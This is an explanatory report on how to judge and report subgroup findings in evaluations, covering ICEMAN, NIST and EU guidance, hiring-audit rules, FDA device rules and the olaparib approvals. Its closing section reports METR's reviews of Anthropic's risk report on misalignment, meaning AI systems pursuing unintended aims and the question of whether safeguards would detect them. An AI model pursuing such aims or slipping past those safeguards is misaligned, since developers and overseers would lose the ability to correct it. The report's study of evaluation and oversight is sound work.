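Sun and colleagues also grade how strongly researchers word a claim. A strong claim appears in the abstract without softening words or a call for more research. A weaker one treats the effect as likely, and the weakest only suggests that it is possible. As part of the adaptation, the table pairs these grades with ICEMAN's ratings. The last column follows the ICEMAN manual.

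| Rating | Strength of claim | Wording for the Hausa finding | Estimate to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | The model refuses fewer harmful requests in Hausa than in English. | Separate for each subgroup |
| Moderate | Likely | The model probably refuses fewer harmful requests in Hausa. | Separate, noting the uncertainty |
| Low | Possible | The model may refuse fewer harmful requests in Hausa. This needs a retest. | Overall, noting the uncertainty |
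| Very low | None | Refusal rates varied, but the data do not single out any language. | Overall |

On this scale, the original report should have used the word "may". It should include the counts for Hausa whatever the finding's rating, so that readers can combine them with later results.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, makes the same case for claims that a model is "state of the art". Oh compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one of three lenient checks: that its lead was more than tiny relative to the variation between tasks, that it won on more than 60% of tasks, and that removing up to a fifth of the tasks could not reverse the ranking. Oh points out that more accurate wording needs no new experiments.

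### How far raters and tools agree

There is little evidence that these instruments work. Seventeen users tried drafts of ICEMAN on published claims, but the purpose was to find confusing questions. When Schandelmaier and colleagues published the instrument, they had not yet studied whether different raters reach the same rating. The manual recommends that two people rate each claim separately and then settle their differences. This improves a single rating but doesn't show how often another pair would reach the same one.

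Raw agreement would also be a poor measure, because most subgroup claims are weak. Sun and colleagues planned to report agreement corrected for chance, for which the usual measure is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each put 90% of claims in the lower half of the scale. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of claims even if they rated at random. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or 0.17, which is slight agreement under the guidelines Sun and colleagues adopted.

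Martínez-Puig and colleagues compared three tools for rating subgroup claims: the Sun criteria, ICEMAN and a checklist by Gil-Sierra and colleagues. They applied the tools to a trial of inhaled treprostinil in 326 patients with high blood pressure in the lungs. The trial's investigators had made five post hoc subgroup claims in later papers, all strongly worded. None of the claims passed an interaction test. Each met only one or two of the Sun criteria and got the lowest grade on the other two tools.

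The tools gave different ratings to a sixth result, which the investigators had not claimed. The drug seemed to improve walking distance only in patients with high resistance in the blood vessels of the lungs (interaction p = 0.0009).

| Tool | The five claims | The unclaimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun criteria | 1 or 2 met | 4 met |
| Gil-Sierra checklist | Null | Doubtful |
| ICEMAN | Very low | Moderate |

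"Doubtful" is the third of that checklist's four grades and "moderate" is the second of ICEMAN's, so the two tools placed the same result on opposite sides of the midpoint. One cause is that the tools use different criteria. By Martínez-Puig and colleagues' count, only three of 14 criteria appear in all three tools. Another is that the tools set different thresholds. The trial's plan listed seven factors, which exceeds the Sun criteria's limit of five but meets the Gil-Sierra checklist's requirement of fewer than nine. On ICEMAN, the raters answered "definitely no" to the question about whether the number of tests was small, though the manual suggests "probably no" for seven uncorrected factors.

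One trial can't show how often tools disagree, and the five easy cases add little, since almost any sensible criteria would reject them. Readers most need help with findings in the middle of the scale, and there was only one such finding.

In medicine, it is even harder to establish whether the ratings are right, because researchers rarely try to replicate a subgroup effect. AI evaluators could find out fairly cheaply by rating a few hundred subgroup findings, retesting every one on new items, and checking whether those rated high hold up more than 75% of the time.

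### A low rating does not show that subgroups are alike

A low ICEMAN rating does not show that an effect is the same across subgroups. The scale pairs "low credibility" with "likely no effect modification", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the safeguard works as well in Hausa as in English. Schandelmaier and colleagues designed the tool only for claims that a difference exists, and acknowledge that claims of no difference need other criteria. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria* rates the credibility of a difference between rural and mixed areas as very low, but adds that ICEMAN is not intended to rule out a true difference.

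A finding can get a low rating because the evidence counts against it or because there is little evidence either way. Missing information also lowers the rating, so a developer that doesn't publish its test results could make a real weakness look less credible. In the Hausa example, the interval includes a gap of 16 points, so the evaluators can't claim that refusals are equally strong in both languages.

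The labels also reflect medicine's experience that most subgroup claims are false. Suppose the Hausa evidence is four times as likely if the weakness is real as if it isn't. It should then raise a reader's probability that the weakness is real from 10% to 31%, or from 40% to 73%. Uneven training data across languages can justify a starting probability well above 10%, so the percentages behind ICEMAN's four areas may be too low for such findings.

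Careless wording about a doubtful subgroup can hide harm. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* (Schandelmaier, Schmitt and colleagues, 2020) describes two cancer trials in which a drug lengthened survival for patients with one genetic variant. For patients with another variant, the estimated death rate was 25% higher with the drug, and in one of the trials the 95% interval ran from 2% to 55% higher. The trial investigators wrote of a "lack of response" and an "absence of effect", which a doctor could take to mean that the drug was useless but safe.

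ICEMAN deliberately leaves importance out of its rating, and users are instructed in its manual to consider it separately. Ninomiya, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines*, include importance in a scoring procedure for the Japanese Lung Cancer Society. The procedure gives up to three points for credibility and one each for clinical impact, risk of harm and fit with the guideline's question. A post hoc result in a trial of the cancer drug durvalumab got one point for credibility but three in total, enough to be used in the guideline as supporting information.

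However, findings with low credibility never reach the second stage of that procedure. That is reasonable for a treatment guideline, where the overall result is a sensible fallback. In a safety evaluation, it would drop a possible failure on dangerous requests before anyone had assessed how serious it could be. Evaluators should assess the possible harm of every finding and report it beside the credibility rating. The Hausa result can be rated "low credibility, serious if real, retest before release" without contradiction, and the retest takes 1,000 requests. Assessment bodies must decide separately how likely a failure must be to justify delaying a release, and they can reasonably differ on this.

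## What assessment bodies require

What the evaluators with the Hausa result should put in their report depends partly on who will use it. Bodies that write guidance on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) want clear aims, estimates of uncertainty and careful wording. None of them requires evaluators to name their subgroups in advance, use a particular test or label post hoc findings. By contrast, regulators concerned with discrimination name the groups and want figures for each one, whether or not the differences are statistically significant, but they leave much of the statistical method open.

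The main US document on general-purpose AI is NIST's AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which recommends the three-way split of test items. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to developers of the most powerful models. The UK AI Security Institute and METR mostly publish methods and studies rather than reporting rules.

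New York City's Local Law 144, which concerns demographic groups, covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion. The four-fifths rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI in medical devices.

| Source | Subgroups fixed in advance? | What evaluators report | Test or threshold | Label for post hoc findings | Binding? |
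|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Asks for objectives first | Averages and, ideally, item-level results | Estimates of uncertainty | Asks for qualified claims | No, and still a draft |
| International Network | No, but calls preregistration best practice | Each component of a capability separately | Standard errors or intervals | No rule | No |
| EU Code | No rule | Evaluation results and random samples, sent to the regulator | Validity and reproducibility, with no figure | No rule | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law |
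| UK AI Security Institute and METR | Varies by study | Varies by study | Varies by study | Varies by study | No |
| Local Law 144 | Yes, by the city | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and both combined | None | No rule | Yes |
| Four-fifths rule | Yes, by the guidelines | Records of selection by sex, race and ethnic group | A ratio below 0.8, with significance also relevant | No rule | Guidelines for enforcing binding law |
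| FDA draft on AI devices | Asks for a planned analysis | Performance by patient group and testing conditions | Confidence intervals | No set label | No, but rules for some devices are |

### NIST's draft on benchmarks

NIST accepted comments on the initial draft of AI 800-2 until March 31, 2026. It appears not to have published a final version, and the network's July document still links to that draft. NIST calls the practices preliminary and asked commenters which were established and which were emerging. It also describes adoption as voluntary, so an evaluator can ignore the draft without breaking any rule, although a customer could require its practices in a contract.

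The draft begins with the purpose of an evaluation. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says evaluators should document the capability they want to measure and the intended use of the results. This somewhat limits later claims about subgroups. If the stated aim was to compare two models' overall knowledge of chemistry, readers can see that a finding about organic chemistry was added later. But an aim as broad as "performance in many languages" covers a finding about any of them, so it can't replace a list of subgroups and predictions.

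The last part of NIST's draft covers analysis and reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes its three practices for evaluators: quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify claims. Under the second practice, evaluators should "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and NIST lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

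Item-level results are the most useful information for a reader who doubts a subgroup finding. With them, the reader can recalculate the difference, try other ways of dividing the items and apply a correction that the evaluators left out. The reader also needs a record of the analysis, because item-level results don't show how many comparisons the evaluators looked at before choosing one.

On uncertainty, NIST distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of items, and offers statistical models for the latter in AI 800-3. It also warns that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format", which matters when comparing languages. If a model often misreads the required answer format in Hausa but not in English, adding Hausa questions will narrow the interval around a score that is still too low, and evaluators can't tell from the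 interval that the format was the cause.

Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to go further and treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They point out that average accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks each time.

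Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of 100 tasks. The first always fails the same 30, while the second has a 30% chance of failing each task on each run. Over five runs, the second agent has only a 0.3^5 = 0.24% chance of failing any given task every time, so it probably won't fail any task in all five. Evaluators who notice several failed refund tasks in a single run need to know which kind of agent they have. If the same tasks fail again, the developer has something specific to fix. If different tasks fail instead, refunds were probably not the problem.

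Repeated runs don't correct errors in the answer key. On a customer-service benchmark, the Princeton researchers found grading errors that made confident, correct agents look overconfident. When they used a subset of tasks without the known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting success. Grading errors concentrated in one kind of task would produce a false subgroup difference that would recur on every run.

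Under the proposals for qualified claims, evaluators would not present a single run as proof of reliable capability or assume that a more accurate model is more consistent. They would also say whether a result supports use with human supervision or without it. A 90% success rate could be adequate with supervision but not without it. The same distinction applies to subgroup results, since a reviewer who reads Hausa might catch errors that an unsupervised system would act on.

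### The civil rights groups' objection

Civil rights organisations mainly want NIST to add a fixed list of demographic groups. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations argue that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. They ask for results broken down by protected class, including race, color, national origin, religion, sex, familial status and disability, for AI used in areas such as housing, lending and employment.

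The alliance applied the draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. A well-run benchmark of general accuracy would not reveal that a model steers buyers of different races towards different neighbourhoods. The organisations also want discriminatory outputs to count as worst-case behaviour, which evaluators would have to assess wherever civil rights law applies.

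One of their proposed tests is for disparate treatment, which they define as different outputs for identical inputs across protected classes. Evaluators can run it as a paired comparison, for example by sending 500 housing requests to a model twice and changing only the buyer's apparent race. Suppose the recommended neighbourhoods differ in quality for 60 requests, and Black buyers get the worse neighbourhood in 40 and white buyers in 20. The net difference is 20 out of 500, or 4 percentage points.

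If neither group were at a disadvantage, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur about 1% of the time. That result is significant on its own but not after a Bonferroni correction for seven protected characteristics, which sets the threshold at 0.7%. An evaluator who published only significant results would leave it out. Under NFHA's proposal, the evaluator would report the difference anyway, and a later evaluation could confirm or contradict it.

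The letter sets no sample size, statistical test or correction for the number of groups. With seven independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level is 30%. This is a reason to print intervals beside the results and describe the results carefully, but not to omit any. A fixed list of groups prevents a developer from reporting only those for which its model does well.

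No list can cover everything, and the organisations themselves ask for tests of geographic steering and other location-based discrimination, where the model may never be given a person's race. Evaluators would have to search for those patterns as well as fill in a standard table. In the alliance's test, people who audited the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

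NFHA also ran into a practical obstacle to retesting. Its evaluation used another AI model as the judge, and providers can withdraw such models, which breaks the evaluation. A new judge might score the same answers differently, so a change in a subgroup's results could come from the judge. Evaluators who keep the old outputs can check for this by having the new judge score them too.

### The draft on uplift studies

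AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, and when NIST released the draft, it said guidance on other kinds of evaluation would follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies, NIST SP 2400-801, on November 24, 2026. "SI" appears to stand for superintelligence, which NIST now lists among its topics. CAISSI is taking comments on the draft until February 22, 2027, so evaluators planning an uplift trial now have no settled NIST standard to follow.

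That leaves researchers with proposals such as the 33 guidelines by Kelly and colleagues. Researchers can't easily apply a new standard to a trial already in progress. For example, if they recruit 100 novices and 10 experts this winter, they won't be able to meet a later requirement for equal groups. They still need to write their plan before the first participant starts, whatever the final text contains.

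### What the international network leaves out

The network's ten members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. Its July document is for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, who run existing automated benchmarks. It builds on NIST's draft and gives more detail on how to get a model to perform properly.

The document's glossary gives the clearest endorsement of advance planning by any of these bodies, describing preregistration as "considered best practice" in AI evaluation. Under its demanding definition, evaluators would document, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model. A team that writes its report first, with blanks for the numbers, has to decide early which subgroups will have a row in the table and how it will describe each possible outcome.

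But the endorsement appears only in the glossary. The instructions tell evaluators to specify what they are evaluating before they develop or run anything, which is a much weaker requirement. They don't mention registering a plan or require a list of subgroups. An evaluator could follow every step, notice the low Hausa score at the end and report it without saying when they chose the comparison.

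Several of the instructions would still help with subgroup findings:

- Evaluators should identify the components of a capability and measure them separately where they could otherwise be confused.
- They should use a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of items.
- They should report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals.
- They should tag each log to show whether it comes from debugging, development or the final test.

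The advice on power is of limited use because it doesn't specify which comparison needs the power. An evaluator could follow it by including enough items to compare two models overall, but still have too few to draw reliable conclusions about languages. The log tags may be more useful. If people dispute whether a finding was post hoc, dated and labelled logs can show whether anybody had seen results from the relevant items.

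The International Network also encourages evaluators to read transcripts, particularly of failures, and sort the problems into categories that they can track across runs. This is a good way to discover that a model misunderstands a certain type of instruction. Findings made this way are post hoc because the categories come from the results, but the Network's document has no rule for labelling them.

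The document does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of AI agents, expert assessments and tests of how models tend to behave. The network chose this scope because new evaluators will probably begin with automated benchmarks, and it may cover the other areas later. The scope is sensible for a beginners' guide, but it gives evaluators no help with a successful attack found after hundreds of attempts, or with a trial in which only a few skilled participants seem to benefit.

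Some points the network had agreed on earlier also did not become instructions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises a 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the members agreed that evaluators may need multilingual tests because safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures. The July document mentions languages in its introduction but contains no instruction to compare them.

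The San Diego summary on UK AISI's website suggests why the members haven't settled on detailed rules. They agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and give uncertainty estimates, but not on how flexible report templates should be, what evaluators should keep secret, or what to prioritize when money and staff are short. All three questions affect subgroup testing and reporting. A rigid template could require a row for every language, for instance, but a public table of weak safeguards could help attackers, and a small team may not be able to afford the tests.

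### The European Code

The EU Code is shorter on method than either of those documents but has more legal weight. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter, as the International Network notes, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Each of these bears on a claim that a model is weaker in Hausa:

| Requirement | What it means for the Hausa claim |
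|---|---|
| Internal validity | The gap is real within the test, and not a result of chance, bad translation or an inaccurate judge. |
| External validity | The gap also exists for the requests that Hausa speakers make outside the test. |
| Reproducibility | Another team that follows the same procedure gets a consistent result. |

A strict reader could derive nearly all good subgroup practice from these terms. Internal validity seems to rule out presenting the worst result from 12 languages without accounting for the other 11. But the Code doesn't specify a significance level, a correction, a minimum number of items, or when evaluators must choose their subgroups. One developer could retest the Hausa gap on 1,000 new requests, another could dismiss it as exploratory, and both could argue that their evaluations were valid.

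A developer could meet one of the three requirements without meeting another. For example, rerunning the same requests with the same software could demonstrate reproducibility but not external validity.

Developers who sign the Code send the EU's AI Office their results, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a developer from choosing its most flattering transcripts. Five samples are enough to show how a test worked, but too few to find a weak subgroup. If a model fails on 5% of items, there is a 77% chance (0.95^5) that five random samples will contain no failures. The AI Office can ask for more, and sampling each language separately would be more informative than drawing a larger sample from the whole test.

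Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has placed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them for systemic risks. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other developers must show it in another adequate way. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. Enforcement may therefore give vague terms in the Code a more exact meaning, but developers can't look that meaning up yet.

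### Practice without a rulebook

The UK AI Security Institute and METR have influenced practice mainly by example, through work such as HiBayES and the trial of experienced developers. They often handle subgroups more carefully than the written guidance requires. But their handling varies from study to study, as the error in the HiBayES analysis of reasoning effort shows, and outside readers have no rule to cite when a later report falls short. A short public policy would solve this by committing each organisation to report how many subgroups it examined and which ones it chose in advance, without dictating the statistical model.

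### Local Law 144 and its impact ratios

New York City sets the groups that evaluators must analyze instead of letting them choose. Employers who use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, this gives up to 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 groups.

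For a tool that selects candidates, the calculation is

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The resulting ratio doesn't reflect how far people score above or below the median, so a tool could rank one group much lower within the top half without changing that group's ratio.

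The city requires these figures whether or not a difference is statistically significant. It sets no passing ratio, and according to its guidance, the law doesn't require an employer to take any particular action because of the results. The main statistical concession is that an auditor may exclude from the impact ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

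Two per cent is a poor measure of whether a group is large enough, and a minimum number of people would make more sense. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, although its selection rate could be estimated very precisely. In an audit of 500, the auditor would have to include a group of 10.

The ratio has another weakness, because its denominator is the highest of several uncertain rates. Suppose a tool's true selection rate is 20% for each of seven racial or ethnic groups, with 100 applicants per group. Each observed rate then has a standard error of 4 percentage points. By chance alone, the highest rate will typically be about 25% and the lowest about 15%, so the lowest impact ratio will be just under 0.6. Each group would need about 600 applicants for the lowest ratio to typically reach 0.8. A reader who sees only the ratios could easily mistake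 a fair tool for a severely biased one, so readers also need the counts in the published summary.

Employers with too little data of their own can use data pooled from other employers or, failing that, test data. Pooling makes the rates more precise, but a tool that is fair on average across 50 companies may still be unfair at one that uses it for an unusual job.

The law is still in force and has been enforced since July 5, 2023, but compliance has been low. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers have some discretion in deciding whether the law covers their tools, so many of the others may not have broken it. The 18 audits are still a selected sample, because employers with worrying results have more reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply. The published results may therefore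 look better than those for the tools in general. An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 also found the city's enforcement ineffective.

### When the four-fifths rule and a significance test disagree

Local Law 144 uses the ratio from the Uniform Guidelines but not their threshold. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In employment law, adverse impact means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it.

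Suppose a screening tool selects 10 of 20 men (50%) and 6 of 20 women (30%). The impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, which is below 0.80, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

Fisher's exact test gives a different impression. If the tool had selected 16 of the 40 people without regard to sex, it would have chosen 6 or fewer women about 17% of the time. An equally large difference in the other direction is just as likely, so p = 0.33. The 95% interval for the ratio is also very wide:

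standard error of log ratio = √(1/6 − 1/20 + 1/10 − 1/20) = 0.41

95% interval = 0.60 × exp(±1.96 × 0.41), or about 0.27 to 1.34.

The tool could be selecting women at about a quarter of the men's rate, or at a rate a third higher than the men's. If it had selected two more women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would have been exactly 0.80, which passes.

| Method | Result | Tempting conclusion | What the data support |
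|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | 0.60 | The tool is biased | The observed gap is large enough to investigate |
| Fisher's exact test | p = 0.33 | The tool is fair | Chance could explain the gap, but so could a serious bias |

With samples this small, the four-fifths rule gives many false alarms. If the true selection rate were 40% for both sexes, two groups of 20 would produce a ratio below 0.80, in one direction or the other, about 55% of the time. The significance test, however, would usually miss a difference between true rates of 50% and 30%. An evaluator would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

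The disagreement reverses in large samples. If a tool selected 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.90 and the tool would pass. But the difference would be about seven standard errors from zero, and roughly 500 fewer women would be selected than at the men's rate.

Under the guidelines, a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 may not show adverse impact if the differences are "based on small numbers and are not statistically significant", and a ratio above 0.80 may show it if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". An employer with few applicants can also look at evidence from a longer period or from the same procedure elsewhere. People often leave out these qualifications and treat 0.80 as a strict cutoff.

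Combining evidence is the best way to handle small samples, but it requires people to publish nonsignificant results. If ten employers each reported that the same tool selected 10 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, no single result would be significant (p = 0.33). The combined result would be 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, a difference more than four standard errors from zero. Nobody would find this difference if each employer kept its result private because it was not significant.

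The guidelines now have less force in practice. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. Workers could still sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the order could not repeal and which Congress amended in 1991 to set out how to prove disparate impact claims. But agencies can revise or withdraw their own guidelines, so an employer should check their current status before relying on the 80% figure as a defence.

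### Subgroups in AI medical devices

The FDA's approach is closer to a planned scientific study. Its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant subgroups. These subgroups can be defined by patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, or by the hospital or equipment that produced the data.

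Differences in equipment are easy to overlook in a demographic audit. If a model reads scans less accurately for older patients, the cause may be that their hospital uses older scanners. A developer who sees results broken down only by age might blame age and collect more scans of older people from hospitals with new equipment. Breaking down results by both age and equipment can separate the two explanations, provided the test set includes enough older patients scanned on new machines.

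FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, and a manufacturer can propose another approach. However, binding regulations apply to certain radiology software that helps doctors detect and diagnose disease. The manufacturer's test set must contain enough cases from important groups to characterise the software's performance in each, with a confidence interval. These groups include images acquired in different ways and patients with other relevant diseases.

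This requirement addresses sample size directly, which Local Law 144 doesn't do. Suppose software finds 90% of cancers overall and 27 of 30 cancers in women under 40. Its detection rate in the younger group is also 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 97%. The manufacturer can't conclude that the software works equally well for younger women, because it might miss a quarter of their cancers. With 270 detected out of 300, the interval would narrow to about 86% to 93%.

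The regulation does not specify how narrow an interval must be, and FDA reviewers can consider the device's use when they decide. Missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan, so they may accept more uncertainty about false alarms than about missed disease. The manufacturer must supply an estimate for each important group, even if no difference between groups is statistically significant.

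## Whether shared standards would bring verdicts into line

Two assessment bodies can examine the same study and still reach different verdicts about one of its subgroups. In 2022 and 2023, for example, the European and US drug regulators (the EMA and the FDA) both accepted olaparib for advanced prostate cancer on the basis of one trial, PROpel. The EMA accepted it for patients with or without a BRCA mutation, but the FDA accepted it only for patients with one. Both agencies published their reasoning, so readers can work out how much of the disagreement a shared standard would have removed.

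### One trial, two approvals

Olaparib blocks PARP, a protein that cells use to repair DNA. Such drugs work best against tumours in which another repair gene is faulty, especially BRCA1 or BRCA2. Those two belong to a larger set, the homologous recombination repair (HRR) genes.

The manufacturer, AstraZeneca, enrolled 796 men whose cancer had spread and no longer responded to hormone-lowering treatment, and did not select them by mutation. All took the standard drug abiraterone, half with olaparib and half with a placebo. The median time until the cancer grew or the patient died, the trial's main outcome, was 25 months with olaparib and 17 without. The hazard ratio was 0.66 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.81), so growth or death occurred at about two-thirds of the rate in the placebo group. For death alone, the hazard ratio in the final data was 0.81, but the p-value of 0.054 missed the trial's threshold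 of 0.038.

| | EMA | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2022 | May 2023 |
| Patients covered | Those for whom chemotherapy is not clinically indicated | Those with a BRCA mutation |
| Survival data | Interim, hazard ratio 0.83 | Final, hazard ratio 0.81 |
| Main basis | The planned overall result | An unplanned analysis by BRCA status |

EMA's *Assessment report* (2022) lists nine factors by which AstraZeneca planned to break down the main result. They include age, region and HRR status, but not BRCA status on its own. The FDA (2023) wrote in its briefing document that the trial had no planned analysis by BRCA or HRR status, then corrected this in an addendum (FDA, 2023). AstraZeneca had planned no analyses by BRCA status, but it had planned some by HRR status, outside the procedure that limited the trial's chance of a false finding.

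The EMA gave most weight to the overall result. It treated the HRR analysis as exploratory, noting that the trial was too small to measure effects within HRR subgroups, although its own committee had recommended in 2018 that the trial be large enough to do so. It concluded that the subgroup data did "not preclude use" in patients without mutations. Its report describes a clear benefit in every HRR subgroup but also lists a contrary result as an uncertainty: among patients whose tissue test found no HRR mutation, the hazard ratio for death was 1.10 (interval 0.77 to 1.57). The EMA therefore required AstraZeneca to supply final survival results for each mutation subgroup by April 2023.

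The FDA divided the patients by how certain their BRCA status was. The tissue test had failed or was missing for a third of them, and the blood test found only 74% of the mutations that the tissue test found, so one negative result could not rule out a mutation.

| BRCA status | Patients | Hazard ratio, growth or death | Hazard ratio, death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation on either test | 85 | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.46) | 0.30 (0.15 to 0.60) |
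| Undetermined | 284 | 0.66 (0.46 to 0.94) | 0.73 (0.52 to 1.03) |
| No mutation on both tests | 427 | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.11) | 1.06 (0.81 to 1.39) |
| Last two groups combined | 711 | 0.77 (0.63 to 0.96) | 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14) |

The FDA acknowledged that nobody had planned this analysis but argued that it was credible because the same pattern appeared in trials of similar drugs and in other PROpel outcomes, and because the larger subgroups were well balanced between olaparib and placebo. It also pointed to the drug's side effects. For example, 18% of patients on olaparib needed a blood transfusion, compared with 4% on placebo. The agency feared that the drug might be a "toxic placebo" for patients without a BRCA mutation.

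The FDA's advisory committee voted 11 to 1, with one abstention, in favor of restricting the olaparib combination to patients with BRCA-mutated metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC Votes Yes to Olaparib Combination Being Restricted to BRCAm mCRPC*. The FDA approval notice cites the exploratory analysis of the 85 patients with a BRCA mutation.

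### What the agencies disagreed about

The evidence for an interaction is strong. The log hazard ratios for death differ by 1.26 (standard error 0.38) between patients with a mutation and those with two negative tests, which gives z = 3.3 and p = 0.0009. The test was post hoc, but BRCA status was the most obvious characteristic to examine in a trial of this drug.

A strong interaction shows that olaparib helps patients with a mutation more, but it doesn't show whether the drug helps the others at all, which is mostly what the agencies disagreed about. For patients with two negative tests, the confidence interval for the effect on the risk of death runs from a 19% reduction to a 39% increase. The EMA included these patients in its approval because the data did not show harm, while the FDA excluded them because the data did not show enough benefit.

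The FDA's case for possible harm depends heavily on how it grouped the patients. It estimated that only 2% to 7% of the undetermined group had a BRCA mutation, so that group should have responded almost like the patients with two negative tests, whose hazard ratio was 1.06. Assuming 7% hidden mutations, a rough average of the log hazard ratios predicts a ratio of about 0.97 in the undetermined group, but the observed ratio was 0.73. The difference between 0.73 and 1.06 has a p-value of 0.09, so chance could easily have produced it, although patients whose tissue tests failed may also differ in other ways. The combined ratio of 0.92 is probably the better guide for patients with no known mutation, and it gives little sign of harm.

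The FDA also reported the combined figures and accepted that olaparib delayed the cancer's growth in these patients by a median of five months. It called this delay modest for a drug that patients would take for a long time alongside one that already worked. That is a judgement about whether the delay is worth the side effects, and two agencies that agreed on every figure could still disagree about it.

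Healio's *FDA committee favors restricting prostate cancer regimen to BRCA-positive subgroup* (2023) quotes one of the restriction's critics, Nieva, who worried that the same approach could justify removing any subgroup whose survival result crossed 1, the point of no effect. The worry is reasonable for small subgroups. If olaparib cut the death rate by 19% in everyone, a subgroup with as few deaths as the BRCA one would still show a hazard ratio above 1 about 28% of the time, compared with about 6% for a group as large as the one with two negative tests. Nieva also argued that the FDA was ignoring evidence of benefit in patients with other repair defects. That suggests a third possible verdict, approval for everyone with an HRR mutation, which would have covered 226 of the trial's patients instead of 85.

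### Outside reviews of an AI company's risk reports

There is no known documented case in which two assessment bodies reached different verdicts on an AI system over a subgroup finding. Few bodies publish formal verdicts on AI systems, and they rarely judge the same system on the same evidence, so we can infer little from this about how often they would disagree.

The closest published cases are METR's reviews of risk reports by the AI company Anthropic. They concern whole arguments about catastrophic risk, not disputes about subgroups, but they show an outside reader agreeing with a conclusion while judging the evidence for it weaker than the company did.

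Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend), including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

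How long a verdict holds depends on the reason for it. A risk that is low because safeguards work may stay low when a more capable model arrives, but one that is low because the model can't do much harm could rise with the next model. Two bodies that both write "low risk" for different reasons may therefore disagree about what to expect from later models.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI systems speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the evidence as showing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.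 Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations about future models, not observations of current ones.

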